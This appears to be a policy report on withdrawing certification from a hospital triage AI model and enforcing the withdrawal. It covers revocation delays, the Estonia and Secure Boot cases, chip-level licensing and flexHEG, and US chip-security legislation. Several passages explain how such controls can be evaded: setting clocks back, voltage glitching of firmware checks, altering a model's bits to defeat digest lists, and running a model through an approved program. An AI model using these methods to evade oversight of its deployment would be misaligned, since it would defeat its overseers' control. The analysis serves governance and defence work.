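If the service that issues a server's 24-hour credentials downloads the certifier's status list once a day, the server could continue for nearly two days after a withdrawal. This would happen if the withdrawal came just after one download and the service renewed the credential just before the next.

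The table shows the worst cases for a hospital with 10,000 emergency patients a year if the certifier withdrew the certificate because 5% of the assistant's answers had become harmful.

| Arrangement | Longest use after withdrawal | Patients ranked | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute reports, reference values changed at once | 5 minutes, or 10 if the server goes silent | fewer than 1 | almost none |
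| 15-minute credential | 15 minutes | fewer than 1 | almost none |
| 24-hour credential | 24 hours | 27 | 1 or 2 |
| 24-hour credential, status list checked daily | 48 hours | 55 | about 3 |
| Key refused, server restarts monthly | 30 days | about 820 | about 41 |
| 90-day offline licence | 90 days | about 2,470 | about 123 |

If withdrawals came at random moments, the average delay would be about half of each figure. The offline licence is a signed file that the server checks against its own clock, without contacting anyone. It would suit a ship or a remote clinic, but an administrator could extend the licence by setting the clock back, unless the hardware protects the clock.

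Short delays make the assistant less reliable. Under the ten-minute rule, a twelve-minute network fault would switch it off even if nothing was wrong with the model. A credential lasting a few hours would outlast most faults and expose only a handful of patients after a withdrawal. For a hospital with a dependable connection, that seems a better compromise than either extreme in the table.

### Estonia's identity cards, 2017

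Estonians use their identity cards to log in to services and sign documents online. The chip on each card holds a secret key, backed by a digital certificate in the owner's name. In 2017, researchers found that Infineon's software for creating such keys was faulty, although the chips had passed Common Criteria evaluations. With enough computing power, an attacker could calculate the secret key from the public one and impersonate the owner.

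A warning had circulated in the EU on 20 June, but it named two card products that Estonia didn't use and the company that assembled them, not the chip maker. The *sec-certs* researchers later tested whether Estonia could have worked out that the warning concerned its cards. They followed the certificates of the two named products to two Infineon chips, and from there to more than a hundred other products. Estonia's card was not among them, because it used a different Infineon chip with the same faulty library. They found it only by searching for the library's version number.

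According to Postimees' *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*, a representative of Gemalto, the card's manufacturer, said he had told Estonia about the flaw in June. Estonian agencies replied that the information had been very vague.

RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), from the country's Information System Authority, gives most of the main dates:

| Date | What happened |
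|---|---|
| 30 August 2017 | Researchers inform the authority |
| 25 October | The authority releases a software update for the cards |
| 31 October | Large-scale updating begins, with technical problems |
| 3 November | The police and border guard suspend the certificates of 760,000 cards |
| Early December | 327,000 users have updated their cards |
| 1 April 2018 | Date set for permanently revoking the certificates of cards not yet updated |

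The authorities left the certificates valid for 65 days after the researchers' warning. RIA's *ID-cards affected by the security risk can be renewed from November* quotes its director as saying, when the authority announced its plan for updating the cards, that nobody had reported a stolen digital identity. But the risk grew with time, and the authorities suspended the certificates only nine days after the update was released, when only about 40,000 cards had been updated, according to Postimees' *ID-card certificates to be suspended tonight*. From 3 to 5 November, the authorities reserved remote updating for about 35,000 people who needed their cards for work, including doctors. The law also required the authorities to notify every holder, which took until 6 November.

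Estonia had three advantages that a joint certifier should try to copy. Its cards could be updated through any computer with a card reader, and their firmware contained more than one cryptographic library. Estonia could also suspend certificates, while other countries had to revoke theirs, according to RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). Holders could restore a suspended card with an update, so the authorities could act before most people had updated. In the meantime, people could reach online services with mobile-ID, which works through a phone and had 160,000 users by December, 26,000 more than before.

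For the triage assistant, the spare library would correspond to a second firmware release or engine that the certifier has already tested. The 35,000 priority users would correspond to the hospitals with the fewest staff available to do triage without the assistant.

### Windows boot software since 2023

Microsoft faced a harder problem, because the block had to go into each computer's firmware. A PC feature called Secure Boot checks the signature of every program that loads before Windows. In 2022 Microsoft repaired a flaw in the boot manager, the program that starts Windows, but the old versions still had valid signatures. An attacker with administrator rights or physical access could therefore put one back and exploit the flaw. Malware called BlackLotus did this, which let it run before Windows and most security software started.

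To stop it, Microsoft had to add the old boot managers to the firmware's list of forbidden software. Microsoft's *Guidance related to Secure Boot Manager changes associated with CVE-2023-24932* (2023) warned that a mistake could stop a computer from starting. The company therefore released the protection in May 2023 but left it switched off, and planned to enforce it in the first quarter of 2024.

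Microsoft changed its plan after finding several ways around its first fix, which blocked old boot managers mainly by version number. Ogbuanya (2024), in *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers*, explained that the company would instead stop trusting the 2011 certificate used to sign them all. This is more thorough, but it blocks recovery disks, USB sticks and network servers that start computers with the old software. The servers are especially hard to update, because an administrator can't move one to the new software until every computer it starts trusts the new certificate.

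The steps therefore have to follow a fixed order. A computer first adds a new 2023 certificate to those it trusts, then installs a boot manager signed with it, and only then blocks the old certificate. While Secure Boot stays on, nobody can reverse the last step, even by reformatting the disk. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023, with later updates) lists machines that can't yet take the change, including some HP and Arm computers and certain virtual machines that would no longer start.

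In June 2026, three years after the first release, Microsoft still had no date for enforcement and was promising at least six months' notice.

The delay left computers exposed. UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows* reports that the security company Kaspersky found similar malware on computers that had every update installed but whose administrators hadn't manually revoked the old certificate. A Kaspersky researcher noted that administrators rarely do anything more after installing updates, and that Microsoft's instructions are buried deep in its website.

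Revocation also became harder when the key that authorises changes to the forbidden list on older PCs expired on 24 June 2026, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026). The expiry didn't block any vulnerable software. PCs that haven't received the replacement key still start normally, but they can't receive new entries in the list, so it can't protect them against threats found later. A joint certifier should replace the keys that sign its status lists well before they expire, and verifiers should reject servers that rely on an outdated list.

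Microsoft also added a simpler defence against old software. The firmware stores a minimum version number, and newer boot managers refuse to run if their own number is lower. One number can block many old releases that would each need a separate entry in a list.

For the triage assistant, the certifier should put the block in the verifier wherever it can. It could remove a digest from the reference values within minutes and restore it as quickly if the removal was a mistake. Permanent changes to a GPU's firmware should wait until the hospital has installed the replacement and the replacement has passed its tests. The block should be on by default, because many hospitals would never turn it on themselves.

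### Copies, silent machines and hospitals without a fallback

Withdrawing a certificate cannot recall an open-weight model. The triage assistant's 70 gigabytes can be downloaded in less than ten minutes over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, so a technician could load the same files on a spare server the same afternoon the certifier withdrew the certificate. Encrypting the weights offers more control, but a key service that withholds the key can't disable copies that someone has already decrypted.

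A withdrawal also has no effect on a machine that never checks whether its certificate is still valid. A clinic might run the assistant on a closed network, or connect it to a screen that displays urgency levels without checking any evidence. Equipment stays in use for a long time. Eurosmart gives the example of passport software that is first used a year after certification, goes into new passports for three years, and remains in the last of them for ten more, 14 years in all. The certifier should therefore keep a list of every hospital that uses a certificate, with a telephone number, and send an inspector to those that don't confirm they have stopped using it.

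Withdrawing a certificate does not help patients whom the assistant has already ranked. If the fault began with an engine update in March and the certifier discovered it in June, doctors would have to review three months of cases. The notice of withdrawal should include the date when the fault probably began and the kinds of patients it affected.

Stopping the assistant can be dangerous. Estonia's cards gave access to nearly 5,000 public and private services, and for most of them paper signatures and in-person visits were no longer an acceptable alternative. Without mobile-ID, many people would have lost access. After several years with the assistant, some nurses may never have ranked patients without it, and the hospital may have cut staff on each shift. A sudden stop on a busy night could then lead to long queues and missed emergencies.

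The certifier could reduce this danger by making a fallback a condition of the certificate. The hospital might have to run one shift a month without the assistant and show that patients still see a doctor in time. If the fault were limited, the certifier could also restrict the certificate, for instance by requiring a doctor to check every patient with possible stroke symptoms.

Eurosmart recommends that passport authorities use software from several sources, so that one flaw doesn't affect every document. A hospital could likewise keep a second certified model ready. A second model on the same eight B200s could take over if the first underrated strokes, but a flaw in the GPU firmware would stop both.

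## Building chips that run only certified models

A clinic that never checks its model's certificate can keep using the model after it has been withdrawn. Some researchers therefore want to build enforcement into the chip, so that a GPU would not run without a valid licence, even if its owner wanted it to.

Attestation alone can't restrict a chip to certified models. Petrie and Aarne point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that protected hardware makes it harder to falsify a record of what a machine ran, but the owner can always run something else and produce no record. Withholding a decryption key works only if the weights are secret, and anyone can download the triage model's weights.

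### Licences that run out

The quickest proposal needs no new hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple form of "offline licensing", in which the chip maker adds a licence check to the GPU's firmware. A licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that contains a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The firmware uses it as follows:

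1. It checks the regulator's signature and confirms that the licence is for this chip.
2. It checks that the licence number is higher than any it has accepted before, and records the number permanently so that nobody can use the licence twice.
3. It counts down the allowance while the GPU works.
4. At zero, it halts the GPU until it finds another valid licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At about two billion cycles a second, it lasts just under six days, so the hospital's eight GPUs would need about 500 licences a year.

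The permanent record limits how short a licence can be. Petrie suggests storing the record in tiny fuses, which a chip can blow but not restore, and guesses that a GPU has tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last about 19 months with six-day licences and five years with 18-day licences. But the longer licences would let a withdrawn assistant run for up to 18 more days, or longer if the hospital had saved up licences. Petrie would therefore have regulators ask for proof that a chip had used its old licences before they issue new ones.

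Firmware is also open to physical attack. GPUs normally run only firmware signed by their maker, but Petrie and Aarne describe a common technique that can make some chips accept forged firmware by disturbing the voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. Doing this to thousands of GPUs would be much harder than doing it to one.

Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and, in the best case, deploy the system within a year. That hadn't happened by April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still rated licence-controlled off-switches as needing research and development, the category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. The rating covers a sturdier design by Petrie that spreads thousands of small licence checks across the chip. Ten thousand of these checks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

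### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design called flexHEG. Each GPU would share a sealed enclosure with a much simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the GPU would pass through this processor, which could sign statements about the GPU's work or block work that broke a rule.

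Sensors in the enclosure would detect attempts to open it, and a separate circuit would then wipe the secret keys and, optionally, blow fuses that permanently disable the GPU. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough for checking past work, because inspectors can look for damage later. Enforcing a rule about future work requires an enclosure that also wipes the keys, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could otherwise break the seal and keep using the chip.

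Nobody has built such an enclosure for a data-centre GPU. Petrie and Aarne found four small cryptographic devices, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, that held the highest physical security rating under FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken these, although researchers did break an older IBM device. A GPU gives off far more heat than these devices, and that heat has to escape through the enclosure without creating an opening for an attacker.

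The guarantee processor would accept a new rule only if enough parties, chosen in advance, had signed it. The signatories could be the GPU's owner alone or a group of governments, and different rules could need different signatures. The processor could also require updates regularly, such as every three months, and block the GPU if one didn't arrive. For the triage assistant, the certification body could sign changes to the list of approved models, while a change to the list of signatories might also need the hospital's consent.

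Adding the processor to existing servers would be quicker than redesigning the GPU. Petrie and Aarne consider a replacement network card the most promising candidate, because the data that GPUs in different servers exchange passes through it. This suits the training of large models better than it suits the hospital's triage model, which runs inside one server. There, the card would handle little more than the nurse's questions and the model's answers. A card enforcing the joint certificate could sometimes read GPU memory directly, but the certificate requires NVIDIA's protected mode, which blocked other companies' devices from doing so when Petrie and Aarne wrote.

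### Recognising the triage model

Petrie's clock-cycle licence turns a whole GPU on or off, so a hospital with a valid licence could load any model. Enforcing a joint certificate requires the hardware to recognise the certified model, and this requirement is the weakest part of the idea.

The obvious method is to put the model's digest in the licence. The guarantee processor would compute a digest of the weights as they arrived, start the GPU only if the two digests matched, and then lock the memory holding the weights against changes. But the engine splits the 70 gigabytes among eight GPUs and may rearrange the numbers to suit the chip, so the data reaching each GPU would not match any file on the certifier's list. The certifier would need to publish eight more digests for each way of splitting the model. The processor would also need a way to identify which incoming numbers are weights,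 because the GPU handles weights, questions and partial results alike as numbers to multiply.

A simpler design would have the GPU accept only a signed inference engine, which can check the weight files as it loads them. The GPU would then resemble a games console, which runs only programs its maker has approved.

Either way, a digest identifies one exact file, and many different files can hold practically the same model. The triage model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 560 billion bits. Flipping any one of them would change the digest, but nearly all of these flips would leave the medical advice practically unchanged. Someone could also disguise the model by reordering the intermediate results that many layers add up, which affects only the rounding. Ten such results can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and a real layer has thousands of them.

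### Permitted and forbidden lists

These disguises would defeat a list of forbidden models. If the certifier added the withdrawn assistant's digest to such a list, a technician could change one bit of the model and keep running it. The chip would need to detect models that resemble a forbidden one, and any such test makes mistakes. Ansari cites software that distinguishes AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, based on signals such as power use and network traffic. That is an easier task than telling two language models apart, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it.

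Suppose a detector for forbidden models is right 95% of the time, and one job in 1,000 uses a forbidden model. Out of 100,000 jobs, it would catch 95 of the 100 forbidden ones and wrongly block 4,995 permitted ones.

In 2021 NVIDIA limited the speed of some gaming GPUs when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on one of them, and by May 2022 mining software could get around the limit entirely. Petrie expected offline licensing to be simpler to build because it doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another.

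A chip that accepts only models on an approved list also rejects disguised copies of forbidden models, because an altered copy isn't on the list. To get past the check, an attacker would need to make a different file with the same digest as an approved model, which is impractical. The list also stays short because it might contain only the supplier's 72 configurations, whereas the variations on a forbidden model are practically endless. The chip doesn't have to store the list if each licence carries the approved digests and the chip holds the certifier's public key.

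A chip restricted to a permitted list could still run an uncertified model. Physics simulations and language models both multiply large tables of numbers, so if the list included a flexible simulation program, someone could use it to run a language model supplied as data. An approved engine that accepts adapters would have a similar gap. The list therefore has to cover programs as well as weights, and the programs have to be narrow. That is workable for a server that only does triage, but nearly unworkable for a university whose researchers write new programs every day.

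Petrie and colleagues include some baseline rules that don't depend on recognition, such as a maximum number of connected GPUs for small-scale users. Such a limit could keep a small user from training the largest models. It would not restrict the triage assistant, because any limit loose enough for ordinary research would allow a single server with eight GPUs.

### How long the old chips would last

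Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Based on past generations of NVIDIA chips, older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. If one started in December 2026, the older chips would stop being useful for that work between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The one-to-four-year estimate is a rough guess, and the total would grow if companies bought new chips more slowly. Ansari cites an earlier estimate of five and a half to eight years.

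Both estimates are too optimistic for the hospital, because the triage model isn't at the frontier. It could run on today's B200s for as long as they work, and more slowly on an ordinary CPU with enough memory. Chip licences could eventually limit who trains the largest models, but they would take much longer to control a modest open-weight model that already exists.

Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. These ratings bear most directly on enforcement:

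| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Deployable now |
| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Near-term |
| flexHEG and similar verified claims | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development |
| Remote disabling | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
| Several states jointly approving a training run | Speculative |

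Ansari took the more cautious rating wherever sources disagreed.

### What supporters hope to gain

The main argument for flexHEG concerns rival states, which may hesitate to restrict their own AI developers without evidence that their competitors are doing the same. An inspector whom both sides trust is hard to find, so Petrie and colleagues want the hardware to take the inspector's place. Guarantee processors in thousands of GPUs could combine their records and certify that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. A leading country could also let a rival use its model privately on approved GPUs, with safeguards that the rival couldn't remove.

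Supporters also want the withdrawal of a certificate to take effect without anyone's cooperation. Petrie and colleagues argue that terrorists may not care about punishment and powerful states can resist it, but a GPU with an expired licence stops in either case. The clinic that never checks its certificate would also lose its assistant when the licence ran out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, proposing a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits on computing, offline licences and restrictions on where models can run, so that training a dangerously powerful model would be technically infeasible as well as illegal.

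Chip makers might benefit too. In the workshop report *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that governments could allow chip sales to more countries if they could locate the chips and switch off any that were smuggled.

### What critics fear

Much of the criticism is about who would control what the chips can run. O'Gara and colleagues list as a possible advantage that chip makers could enforce their own terms of service, for instance by stopping customers from training AI on cheaper gaming GPUs. A hospital might reasonably see that as a supplier deciding how the hospital can use equipment it has paid for. Petrie would keep chip makers out of licensing decisions because of their conflict of interest.

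Giving the keys to one government creates a different problem. Ansari describes remote disabling as a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable. Sharing the keys helps, but how much depends on how many signatures each update needs. Suppose three authorities share the keys, and each has an independent 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign a quarterly update. If all three must sign, 27% of updates fail. If any two are enough, only 2.8% fail. But if GPUs stop working without an update, requiring all three signatures lets any one authority shut down everyone's chips, and requiring two lets two authorities shut down the third's. The chips could instead keep running under the old rules during a dispute, but then a state could avoid a new restriction by blocking the update.

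Thieves would also target the regulator's key, since they could use it to license any chip. A failure at the licensing office could stop every certified hospital's assistant at about the same time. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group.

O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed mechanisms could expose trade secrets, enable government surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. Even a simple licence reveals how heavily an owner uses its GPUs, through the rate at which the owner requests new licences.

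Permitted lists would be hardest on open models and research. Volunteers who compress a model or improve an inference engine would need a signature before anyone could run their work. A student who tried 20 variants of a model a day would need 100 signatures in a working week, while even the quick evaluation of an engine update takes about a week. A research exemption would help the student, but anyone else could claim it too.

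Distrust between the United States and China may be the most serious obstacle. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, which the company denied. Publishing the guarantee processor's design would reassure a rival only if the rival could confirm that the finished chip matched it. Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an unsolved research problem. They also urge caution about verification tools that can be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. For rival states, devices that only report seem a more realistic start, because a mistake or betrayal would expose information but wouldn't shut down a country's computers.

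### What the United States is about to require

American lawmakers have backed away from off-switches for chips. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, targets chip smuggling. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the early version would have required manufacturers to equip exported chips to verify their location. It would also have required the government to study mechanisms that check a chip's workload, slow it down or disable it. The organisation argued that such mechanisms could give attackers new ways in.

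NVIDIA's slogan against the proposals was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Other critics compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s with built-in access for the government. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues in support that location checks need only a software update and can't read a chip's data or stop it working. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometres away.

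The bill became milder in Congress. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House foreign affairs committee voted 42 to 0 in March for a version that required neither location tracking nor remote disabling. In June, the bill's House sponsor offered similar text for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). The amendment directs the Commerce Department to require some way of verifying whether exported AI chips have been diverted, but allows inspections and stock checks as well as technical methods. It doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or hardware changes. It also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, and the department can waive its requirements under certain conditions.

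Congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act and two related bills in early December 2026 for the final defence package, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips in the class of the hospital's B200s to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers but not endorsed them.

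NVIDIA has itself adopted a form of tracking. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that NVIDIA announced on 30 November that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs must use its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that reads data from the servers and sends it to NVIDIA, with attestation on the newer chips. The program covers more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA has given no date for the new requirement. The program reports on chips and doesn't block them, so a certifier could use it to help find a hospital's GPUs but not to stop them from running a withdrawn model.

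Public funding for stronger verification is at an early stage. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the flexHEG reports. In the summer of 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, listed faster development of verification technology as one of seven priorities for the US government, so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements. Huizenga's text would have the Commerce Department support research on better chip security where necessary, though its purpose is to detect smuggling. Baker and colleagues name AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US defence research agency, as possible funders. They also call for pilot projects and for teams of experts to try to break the designs before any government relies on them.
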